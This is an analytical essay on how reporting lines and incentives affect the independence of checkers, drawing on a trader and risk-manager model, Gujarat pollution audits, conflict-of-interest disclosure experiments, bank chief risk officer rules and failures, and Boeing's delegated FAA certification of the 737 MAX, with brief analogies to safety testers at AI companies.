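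The two assets are worth the same on average, but asset 1 gains more when it succeeds and loses more when it fails. Each succeeds in one of two equally likely states of the world. Before the trader chooses, she and the risk manager see a signal that points to the right asset more often than not. The trader shares in gains and bears no losses, so she tends to prefer asset 1. The risk manager also earns something when an approved asset succeeds. Only after the trader proposes an asset does he learn the cost of the capital that the purchase would tie up, and he approves if his expected reward exceeds that cost. A proposal that goes against the signal is less likely to succeed, so he is usually less likely to approve it, and the trader knows this.

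The interesting case is a signal in favour of asset 2. The trader follows it only if

*p* × *F*(*p h*₂) × *g*₂ > (1 − *p*) × *F*((1 − *p*) *h*₁) × *g*₁

Here *p* is the chance that the signal is right. The trader's rewards when asset 1 or asset 2 succeeds are *g*₁ and *g*₂, and the risk manager's are *h*₁ and *h*₂. *F*(*x*) is the probability that capital costs less than *x*. Each side is the chance of success times the chance of approval times the trader's reward. If the left side is smaller, the trader proposes asset 1 whatever the signal is.

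For example, suppose the signal is right 60% of the time, the cost of capital is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the risk manager earns 1 whenever an approved asset succeeds. He then approves 60% of proposals that follow the signal and 40% of those that go against it. The trader collects her reward with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if she follows the signal and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if she goes against it. She therefore does better by going against it once asset 1 is worth more than 0.36 / 0.16 = 2.25 times as much to her as asset 2. If nobody checked her proposals, the threshold would be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

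The risk manager therefore influences what the proposer puts forward only when her reward ratio is between 1.5 and 2.25. If a success with asset 1 earns her three times as much as the alternative, she proposes it every time. He still blocks most of the proposals that contradict the signal, but she keeps making them because the occasional approval is worth waiting for.

His pay also matters. Suppose he still earns 1 when asset 1 succeeds but only half as much when asset 2 does. He now approves 30% of the proposals that rightly favour asset 2, and the trader's threshold drops to 1.125. A risk manager who shares in the profits can thus make the trader more likely to choose the risky asset than she would be with no risk manager.

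Landier and colleagues proved the general versions of these results. The check becomes less effective as either person's pay depends more on large gains, and usually as the risky asset itself becomes riskier. One remedy they found is to charge more for capital when a proposal goes against the signal. A high enough surcharge always restores good choices in the model, but it works poorly if the information is weak or if market prices understate the risk. They also let the trader offer the risk manager something in return for approval, such as a better-paid job on the trading side. For some levels of pay, this undoes a check that would otherwise have worked, and the range of those levels widens as the trader's reward for success increasingly exceeds the risk manager's.

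An AI product lead resembles the trader if a successful model would make her career and a harmful one would mostly hurt other people. She might keep submitting risky versions for review, accepting that some will be refused. A tester who hopes to join the product team has something to gain by approving them. The analogy probably makes AI companies look better than they are, since the risk manager can block a purchase and a tester usually only advises. But the theoretical model leaves out any superior who could punish the trader for repeatedly ignoring the signal. It covers only two people and one decision, and it contains no data. It helps separate a tester's independence from her effectiveness, since a direct line to the board would not by itself change what the product lead stands to gain.

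### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence that incentives can change findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire and pay their own auditors. A typical audit cost a factory about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably reported measurements they had not taken.

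Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
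- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

Near the end, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

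The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some reporting was still dishonest, and suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit.

The factories then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. Accurate findings seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

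The trial cannot show which reform caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all the reforms. Duflo and colleagues noticed that reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They also doubted that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat visits.

Applying this to AI testers requires some care. The auditors were outsiders with many clients, whereas an employee's whole career may depend on one manager. The engineers could also check a reading by measuring the same chimney a week or two later. A company can also rerun an automated test of a model, but it has no comparable measurement for checking a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Evidence from inside a single company is scarcer. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang on a credit rating agency,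 whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This is at least consistent with the idea that colleagues in different departments can reach different findings about the same product.

### Disclosing the conflict

A company could print a notice on each safety report that its writers answer to the lobbying department, without changing anyone's incentives. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every conflict-of-interest policy relies on some disclosure of this kind. Disclosure is inexpensive, and it seems to let readers allow for bias themselves.

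Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. In their experiment, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value to estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Some estimators whose advisers had this conflict were not told about it, while others saw a notice explaining it in large type.

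The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Advisers also recorded their private estimates. Their advice exceeded these by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by more than $7 when it was disclosed. Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate because she expects the estimator to discount her advice, or she may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate, and those who had read the disclosure guessed higher than those who had not.

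In other experiments, disclosing a conflict of interest reduced bias because advisers had reputations to protect or because clients could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and objected that the clients could tell when an adviser had lied. That is rarely possible in medicine, where a biased doctor usually believes her own advice. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection fits AI testing fairly well. A board may wait years to learn whether a clearance was wrong, and even then it may not know whether the tester was biased or unlucky.

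Disclosure may do more good by discouraging conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein, in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who had to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one. A tester cannot choose her own reporting line, so any such effect would have to work on her employer, who might prefer to change whom the safety team reports to rather than disclose the conflict in every report. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin-jar task again and concluded that disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Testers inside a company have no such competition, because the board cannot switch to another internal safety team.

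Disclosing the conflict of interest to the public would have a different effect from disclosing it to the board. A member of the public who learns that a safety team answers to lobbyists can only guess how biased its report is, and in which direction. Directors can ask for the first draft, order a second test of a model that passed its first, or assign the team to a different manager.

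## Who appoints, pays and dismisses chief risk officers in banks

Paul Moore ran group regulatory risk at HBOS, then one of Britain's largest banks, from 2002 to 2005. His department checked whether executives complied with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator at the time, and he reported to the chief financial officer, Mike Ellis. In early 2009, shortly after Lloyds TSB took over HBOS in a government-backed rescue, Moore described his dismissal in a memorandum to a parliamentary committee. *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (Van Deventer, 2009) reprinted the memorandum.

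According to the memorandum, Moore's team investigated the sales culture at HBOS and concluded that it had got out of control. Moore sent the secretary of the board's audit committee a critical report on Halifax, the retail arm, but the full version was missing from the committee's papers. When Moore circulated it himself, Ellis complained that it looked as if they were "making an issue of it". The committee's chairman thanked Moore and said he now understood how serious the problems were. At a board meeting, Moore advised the directors to consider how much sales growth the bank could achieve without putting customers and colleagues at risk. The minutes left out this advice, and Ellis discouraged him from asking for a correction.

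Moore also suggested to the audit committee that someone in his job should report directly to the non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the bank. He says Ellis strongly reprimanded him for it. The chief executive, Sir James Crosby, later dismissed Moore and wrote that the decision was "mine and mine alone". Moore sued under whistleblowing law, and HBOS settled in 2005, paying him substantial damages and requiring him to keep silent. Moore had been the bank's own contact for whistleblowers, so he could not realistically have used that channel for his own case.

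Crosby disputed this account. In *Sir James Crosby's full statement* (BBC, 2009), he said he had asked Moore to leave during a restructuring that raised the risk function to report directly to the chief executive. He added that an independent investigation for the board had found no merit in Moore's allegations. The bank told the BBC that it had made Moore redundant and replaced him with a banker of 20 years' experience. Moore objected that his replacement had mainly managed sales and had never worked as a risk manager.

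The Financial Services Authority (FSA, 2009) confirmed that it and the accountancy firm KPMG had investigated the allegations and found HBOS's changes appropriate. According to *KPMG faces FRC investigation over HBOS work* (Crump, 2012), KPMG's 2005 report attributed Moore's departure to personality clashes with executives. But KPMG was also HBOS's auditor, and Moore complained that it had not interviewed key witnesses. The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years* reported that the FSA denied relying too heavily on KPMG. The FSA had itself found in 2004 that HBOS's risk functions needed more influence over the business.

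Moore may have been both right about the sales culture and hard to work with. A person whose job is to criticise executives will probably clash with some of them, so a finding of personality clashes is weak evidence about why he lost his job. Keeping him would not necessarily have saved HBOS, because much of his evidence concerned sales to retail customers, whereas the bank's largest losses came from lending to companies.

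Both sides agreed that the chief executive had chosen to remove Moore, and that the risk function began reporting to the chief executive instead of the finance director at about the same time. Reporting to the chief executive usually gives a risk manager more status, but it also put Moore's successor under the person most responsible for the bank's growth. City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that Moore later described this arrangement to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards as a conflict of interest. In its 2013 report on HBOS, the commission criticised the later group risk directors' lack of experience in risk management and observed that their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. In Landier and colleagues' model, the prospect of a better job on the business side can undo a check that would otherwise work.

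### What the reforms require

Sir David Walker reviewed the governance of British banks for the government in 2009. He recommended that a chief risk officer (CRO) be independent of every business unit, report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive or finance director, and be able to approach the committee's chairman directly. He also recommended that a bank get its board's agreement before removing a CRO, and that the chairman of the board or of its pay committee approve the CRO's pay.

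If these rules had covered Moore's post, Crosby would have had to persuade the board to dismiss him. The board might well have agreed, since Crosby claimed that some non-executives had also lost confidence in Moore. But directors would have had to consider Moore's warnings alongside the case for dismissal, and they could have asked why both had come up at the same time.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and regulators agree common standards, went further in its 2015 governance principles:

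- The board or its risk committee approves the CRO's appointment and dismissal, and reviews the CRO's performance, pay and budget.
- The CRO can meet the directors without executives present.
- The CRO has no responsibility for a business that earns revenue and, in principle, does not also serve as finance director, chief operating officer or chief auditor.
- If the bank removes its CRO, it says so publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor.

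The last of these discourages dismissal even when the board is weak or friendly with the chief executive, because investors and supervisors will want to know what the CRO had found. A bank can avoid some of this scrutiny by encouraging an unwanted CRO to resign, although a supervisor may still ask questions.

Basel principles bind a bank only when national authorities turn them into rules. European Union law had already made one such protection binding in 2013 by requiring banks to get approval from the board in its supervisory role before removing the head of risk management.

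The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Section 165(h) requires large bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, to have a board risk committee, but it does not mention a CRO. At least one committee member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The requirement originally applied to publicly traded companies with at least $10 billion in assets, and Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

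The Federal Reserve set requirements for chief risk officers (CROs) in Regulation YY, which it adopted in 2014 and initially applied to holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The CRO oversees the company's risk limits and must report weaknesses and emerging risks to the risk committee. The CRO must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. The company must also ensure that the CRO's pay and other incentives are consistent with assessing the company's risks objectively.

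This is weaker than full dual reporting, in which the board also controls appointment, pay and removal. The regulation covers how pay is designed but not who decides it. A bonus tied to trading profits would be hard to reconcile with the rule, but a fixed salary would easily satisfy it, even if the chief executive set the salary and could end it. The regulation also does not require the committee to approve the CRO's dismissal.

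Those powers came from another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC started a programme of "heightened expectations" for large banks in 2010 and formalised it in 2014 (OCC, 2025). Its heightened standards divide responsibility for risk among front line units, independent risk management and internal audit, which correspond to the three lines model. The head of risk management sits one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board. The board or its risk committee must approve that person's appointment, removal, annual pay and salary changes. No executive from a front line unit may oversee the risk managers.

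The OCC issued these standards as guidelines, so it can choose whether to require a corrective plan from a bank that fails to meet them.

| Reform | To whom the CRO reports | Who approves appointment and dismissal | What it provides on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Review, 2009 | Board risk committee, and the chief executive or finance director | The board must agree to a dismissal | The chairman of the board or of its pay committee approves it |
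| Basel principles, 2015 | The board or its risk committee | The board or its risk committee, with public disclosure of a removal | The board or its risk committee reviews and approves it |
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 165(h) | Requires a risk committee but no CRO | No provision | No provision |
| Regulation YY, 2014 | Risk committee and chief executive | No provision for board approval | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk |
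| OCC heightened standards, 2014 | Chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board | The board or its risk committee | The board or its risk committee approves it |

### Banks that gave risk managers more power before the crisis

In 2012, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid published the study closest to the question of reporting lines. They compared how US banks performed during the crisis of 2007 and 2008 according to whether a bank had a CRO among its top executives and to whom the CRO reported. They measured performance by the return from holding the bank's shares through the crisis and by return on equity, which is profit relative to the shareholders' investment. They also controlled for other features of governance, such as board size and independence and the chief executive's shareholding.

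Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had better returns on both measures than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else, though in the crisis this often meant smaller losses. Standard features of good governance, including independent directors, mostly did not help and were sometimes associated with worse results. One plausible reason is that directors who faithfully served shareholders before the crisis encouraged the risks shareholders wanted.

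This result concerns the reporting line itself, but two differences make it harder to apply to the later rules. It measures outcomes for shareholders, who can profit from risks that would cause heavy losses for depositors or taxpayers. It also compares CROs who report to the board with CROs who report to the chief executive, whereas Regulation YY requires them to report to both. A CRO who reports to both might have the board's protection, or might defer to the chief executive, whom she sees every day.

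Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) covers a longer period and measures risk more directly. They collected information on more than 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010 and combined it into a risk management index. Its parts were:

- whether the company had a CRO
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
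- how the CRO's total pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included directors with banking experience
- whether that committee met more often than was typical.

They combined the six measures using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights each measure according to how it varies with the others. This produces one score for the strength of risk management at each company in each year.

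Companies with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share returns held up better. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by the average fall in a company's shares on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

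Four of the six parts describe the CRO's presence, status and pay, and the other two describe the board committee. None of them records whether the CRO reports to the board. The study therefore supports having a senior CRO and directors who understand risk, but it cannot show that moving the reporting line would help.

Its measures of pay also differ from the test in Regulation YY, which concerns whether a CRO's incentives would distort her judgement. The index records how much she earns compared with her colleagues, so a large bonus for growth could raise her score and bias her findings at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli seem to have been measuring how important the bank considered its CRO, for which relative pay is a reasonable guide. A CRO who is free to challenge the head of trading may still find it difficult to win the argument if she is paid a fifth as much as he is.

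### When CROs encouraged risk

More banks began to appoint chief risk officers (CROs) around 2000, as regulators tried to control risk-taking. Banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives then rose sharply. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower defaults. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) asked whether CROs had helped to cause this growth.

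Pernell and her colleagues studied the derivatives held by 157 of the largest US banks and found that appointing a CRO was associated with greater use of the new derivatives, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, compared the result to making a pyromaniac the fire warden. The comparison is a little unfair, because the CROs were not trying to cause harm. The researchers offered two explanations, neither of which depends on CROs giving in to pressure from above.

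Their first explanation is that CROs came to the job aiming to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning the profit a bank makes for the risk it takes. Suppose a bank has decided it can tolerate a loss of $100 million in a very bad year, and its current business could lose $60 million. A cautious risk manager would keep the remaining $40 million as a margin for error, but one who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns may look for profitable ways to use it. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that CROs had "rebranded themselves" in this way and treated derivatives as tools for raising risk to the edge of the allowed limits.

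The approach works well if the limit is right and the bank measures its risks accurately. But new derivatives had little history from which to estimate losses. If the bank's existing business could actually lose $90 million, adding another $40 million of risk to use the apparent room under the limit would raise the possible loss to $130 million, and the CRO would have reported in good faith that the bank was within its limit.

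The second explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have acted responsibly to feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards. Traders and other managers may have worried less about risk once the bank had appointed a CRO to manage it. In this account, even a diligent CRO could make a bank more dangerous if colleagues became less careful and added more risk than the CRO could offset.

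Dual reporting would not solve either problem. A fully independent CRO can still believe that a safety margin wastes shareholders' money and tell the risk committee so, and directors elected by shareholders may agree. Moral licensing might even increase if the board's involvement further reassures traders.

The finding has its own weaknesses. A bank can buy derivatives without losing money on them, and can use them to protect itself against a borrower's default. A bank's total holdings do not fully show whether the contracts reduced or increased its risk. Because the study measures the arrival of a CRO, it provides little evidence on whether CROs with more power or a reporting line to the board behaved differently.

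Differences in CROs' influence may partly reconcile the derivatives study with Ellul and Yerramilli's results. Many banks in the derivatives study may have appointed a CRO to reassure regulators without giving the CRO much influence, whereas a high score on Ellul and Yerramilli's index required a senior, well-paid CRO and an active committee. The studies also measured different outcomes. A bank might expand its use of derivatives and still suffer smaller share-price falls on its worst days if it used enough of them as insurance.

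### Which came first, the CRO or the caution

Banks chose these arrangements for themselves before the reforms, so the studies may be wrong about cause and effect. A cautious board might both insist on hearing from its CRO and avoid reckless lending. In a comparison of banks, the reporting line would then appear to prevent reckless lending when the board's caution was the cause.

The error could be large. Suppose 50 banks have cautious boards and lose 10% of their value in a crisis, while 50 others have aggressive boards and lose 40%. Suppose also that the CRO reports to the board at 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the aggressive ones, and that the reporting line has no effect on losses. The average loss among banks with a line to the board is (40 × 10% + 10 × 40%) / 50 = 16%. Among the others it is (10 × 10% + 40 × 40%) / 50 = 34%. A researcher who could not observe the boards' attitudes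 would find an 18-point advantage for banks where the CRO reports to the board, even though the difference comes entirely from those attitudes.

Researchers can control for measurable differences, such as the size of the bank or its board, but a taste for risk is hard to measure. Ellul and Yerramilli related each year's risk to the previous year's index, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because banks changed their risk management after a bad year. But a cautious culture can last for decades, so using an earlier index does not remove its influence.

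The finding by Pernell and her colleagues could be biased in the opposite direction. A bank that plans to expand into complicated derivatives has good reason to hire a CRO first, perhaps because regulators expect one or because nobody else there understands the contracts. The new CRO would then be a result of the plan to take more risk. Both findings could be partly wrong for related reasons, since CROs would look better if cautious banks tend to hire them and worse if ambitious banks do.

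The favourable evidence also comes mostly from before the reforms. Aebi and colleagues studied the crisis, and Ellul and Yerramilli's data end in 2010, four years before the Federal Reserve and the OCC adopted their rules. At that time, a bank that gave its CRO unusual power probably wanted the CRO to use it. Once the law requires the arrangement, a reluctant bank has to adopt it too, but it can appoint an agreeable CRO and make the important decisions without them.

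The Dodd-Frank Act allowed a better test because it forced some banks to add a risk committee or CRO. Economists compared those banks with others that already complied, and compared banks just above the Act's size thresholds with banks just below them. Neither comparison showed that the requirement changed how much risk banks took.

That result is discouraging, and it deserves more weight than a correlation among banks that made such changes voluntarily. The rules may still have had a modest effect that the comparisons missed, since few American banks have close to $50 billion in assets. The banks near a threshold are also much smaller than those whose failure would threaten the financial system, and the protections might matter more at a bank with many layers of management. But nobody has shown that requiring a bank to change whom its CRO reports to makes the bank safer.

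### Silicon Valley Bank's missing CRO

Silicon Valley Bank's CRO stepped down in April 2022, and the bank had no successor in place until around the end of the year. Regulation YY's rules on reporting and pay protect whoever holds the job, so they could do little during the roughly eight months the post was vacant.

The timing was poor because the bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, whose value falls when interest rates rise, and the Federal Reserve was raising rates quickly. When the bank revealed its losses in March 2023, depositors withdrew $40 billion in a day and asked for a further $100 billion the next, according to a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. California's banking regulator closed the bank on March 10.

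The bank bought many of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, while it had a CRO, so the vacancy cannot explain how it got into trouble. It had also repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017, which means someone had measured the danger, but the bank did not reduce it enough.

In April 2022, the bank instead changed its model to assume that depositors would leave their money in place for longer, which made the long-term bonds appear less risky. In its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve judged the change poorly supported and pointed out that the bank had not removed any risk. A strong CRO might have refused the new assumption. It matters more here whether the outgoing CRO objected, or could have prevailed, than whether the CRO formally reported to the risk committee.

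The same review found that senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and returns on equity and took no account of risk. Regulation YY's rule on incentives protects the CRO's judgement but does not remove other executives' reasons to resist that judgement.

Fortune (2023) reported that the review called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and that the Federal Reserve also blamed weakened regulation and its own lax supervision. Supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but did not force it to correct them in time. A CRO's direct access to the board is of limited use if directors and supervisors do not act on what they learn.

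The Federal Reserve also had a conflict of interest in that review, because its staff were judging their own institution's supervision. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes a new inquiry, undertaken partly because the first was rushed and limited in scope. In preliminary findings, the firm Starling Trust Sciences assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has since cited the inquiry as showing that supervisors failed to address the bank's vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*).

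### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had a CRO, a board risk committee and a large risk department when it lost about $5.5 billion in 2021. The loss came from one client, Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang. Archegos used derivatives to make huge bets on a few shares. It had to cover the bank's losses if the shares fell, but it had given the bank too little money as security. When the shares collapsed in March 2021, Archegos could not pay.

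A law firm investigated for a special committee of the bank's directors and published its report that July. The report found that the bank had enough risk systems and procedures. The systems had repeatedly shown that Archegos was over its limits, but managers in the business put off demanding more money from a valued client, and risk managers did not press them hard enough. Some staff lacked the experience or standing to do so.

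The most senior executives seem to have learned how dangerous the exposure was only in the week that Archegos collapsed. If so, the CRO's access to the board could not have helped much, because the warning had stopped several levels below. Even if a bank gives its CRO every protection that Walker proposed, a junior risk analyst may still depend on the goodwill of a trading manager. This is an argument for giving some protection to risk staff below the CRO, such as a rule that any limit breach goes to the CRO automatically if the business has not corrected it within a few days.

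The two failures show that a bank can satisfy the rules on reporting while its risk managers lack influence. They do not show that the rules are useless. When a CRO stops a bad trade, there is no collapse to investigate, so public cases are bound to over-represent CROs' failures.

### Proposals to exempt more banks

In December 2025, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). Mondaq gives the figures as 31 and five because it counts organisations, some of which own more than one bank.

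The OCC argues that the change would let smaller banks design risk management to suit their own business, while supervisors concentrate on the banks that could do the most damage. This argument has some appeal because there is little evidence that the required arrangements reduce risk. The standards would still cover a smaller bank if its parent owned a bank above the threshold. The OCC could also apply them to any bank it considered highly complex or unusually risky, although it might be late to recognise such a bank.

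Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, far below the proposed threshold. But it is an imperfect example to use against the proposal, because it had a state charter and the OCC's standards never applied to it.

The proposal had not appeared in the OCC (2026) list of final rules by early September 2026. By then, the OCC had also withdrawn related guidelines on how large banks should plan their recovery from a crisis. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. An examiner who finds a CRO's post vacant may therefore have to explain how the vacancy threatens the bank's finances before insisting that the bank fill it. At Silicon Valley Bank, that would have been much easier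 to explain in March 2023, when the bank failed, than in May 2022.

In October 2026, Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve would reorganise supervision into five regions and raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). Congress had already raised the general threshold for section 165 from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018, while letting the Federal Reserve apply that section's standards to companies with at least $100 billion (Federal Reserve, 2026). If the new thresholds extend to Regulation YY's rules on CROs, the dual-reporting requirement could stop applying to some banks.

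Even if Regulation YY does not change, the OCC's proposal would remove the stronger of the two American protections at about 30 banks. Their CROs might still have to report to a risk committee, but the OCC's standards would no longer require a chief executive to get the directors' approval before dismissing the CRO. Each bank could decide whether to keep that safeguard.

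## Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft for the regulator

Some Boeing engineers approve parts of an aircraft's design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of civil aviation. Boeing employs and pays them, but when they give these approvals they must decide as the FAA would. A bank's chief risk officer, by contrast, acts for the bank whose risks she judges.

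The FAA issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design and then an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft that leaves the factory. It does not have enough staff to check everything itself, so Congress lets it delegate work to qualified people in the industry. Regulators in other countries do much the same. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A good argument for delegation is that an engineer who has spent 15 years on one company's flight controls will usually understand them better than an official who sees them a few times a year.

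The House report calls for some caution because Democratic staff wrote it and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff chose which documents to quote, but many of them are Boeing's own emails and test records, which are informative even to a reader who rejects the committee's conclusions.

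### From individual designees to a company unit

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individuals as designated engineering representatives. Some were independent consultants, and others worked for manufacturers such as Boeing. The manufacturers' employees already had a conflict of interest because the company paid them. But the FAA chose them and could decline to renew their appointments, and an FAA official supervised their work and spoke to them regularly.

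The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) system in 2005 and had fully introduced it by 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees who act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA let experienced companies such as Boeing appoint and manage these employees with little FAA involvement. While it was developing the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of them, whom it called authorised representatives. The FAA's rules require these employees to act independently of the company when they do this work, and require the company to protect them from conflicting duties and from interference, including its own.

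The FAA wanted the change so that its experts would spend less time answering inquiries from Boeing's representatives. Boeing managers and advisers began to filter those inquiries. The FAA also meant to delegate routine, low-risk designs and keep its own engineers for anything new or critical to safety.

That plan depended on having enough engineers. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24, or about one for every 60 representatives, and only six of the 24 were senior. The House committee took these figures from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from NASA, the FAA and other civil aviation authorities. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work.

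### One approval under both systems

Suppose Boeing changes an aircraft's software so that a computer can move part of the tail in more situations. Someone must confirm that the pilots could cope if the software went wrong. Boeing's designers write an analysis that assumes pilots would recognise and correct the fault within a few seconds. The engineer who must approve the analysis doubts this.

Under the older system, a Boeing engineer who certifies aircraft for the FAA holds an FAA appointment and regularly talks to the FAA engineer who oversees her. She can ask him whether the agency would accept an assumption in an analysis, and he might want to see a simulator test first. Her manager at Boeing may be impatient, but he did not appoint her and cannot easily stop the conversation. If she approves the analysis carelessly, she risks losing her appointment.

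A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," he said. The threat may have been weaker than he remembered, because the FAA seldom removed designees and once took more than three years to remove one whose work had concerned it.

Under ODA, the same engineer is appointed by Boeing and takes her doubt to a manager or adviser there. The international review found that Boeing's procedures let representatives contact the FAA office only on technical points about an agreed method of showing compliance. A worry that the whole assumption is unrealistic might not count as one of those points. If her colleagues persuade her, or she gives up, the FAA receives an approval with no sign that anyone had doubts. If the FAA has delegated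 that part of the work, its own engineers may never study the analysis.

The FAA can prevent this by keeping the approval for itself. At the start of the 737 MAX project in 2013, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated tasks included safety documents on new flight control software, which the FAA had at first kept for its own staff.

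### What the representatives knew about MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to fit larger engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some situations, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

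The House committee found several occasions on which authorised representatives had known something relevant.

| When | What one or more representatives knew | What happened inside Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing feared that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative approved describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system |
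| 2015 | MCAS relied on a single sensor | Colleagues did not investigate the concern thoroughly, in the committee's view |
| 2015 to 2018 | In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing kept its assumptions about how quickly pilots react |
| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had struggled to counteract it | Boeing found no real breach of a requirement and made minor adjustments |
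| 2017 | An alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing kept delivering them |

Boeing disputed the committee's account of 2013, saying its team had agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same record showed Boeing planned to use the name internally and to call the system an addition to "Speed Trim" externally.

The representatives did not tell the FAA about the matters from 2015 onwards. Nobody needed to silence them. Some raised their doubts with colleagues and did not pursue them after getting an answer. No rule specifically required them to report such concerns to the FAA. An engineer may feel she has done her duty once the designers have dealt with her question, especially if everyone she normally reports to works for the same company. Either habit or fear for her career could discourage her from going further.

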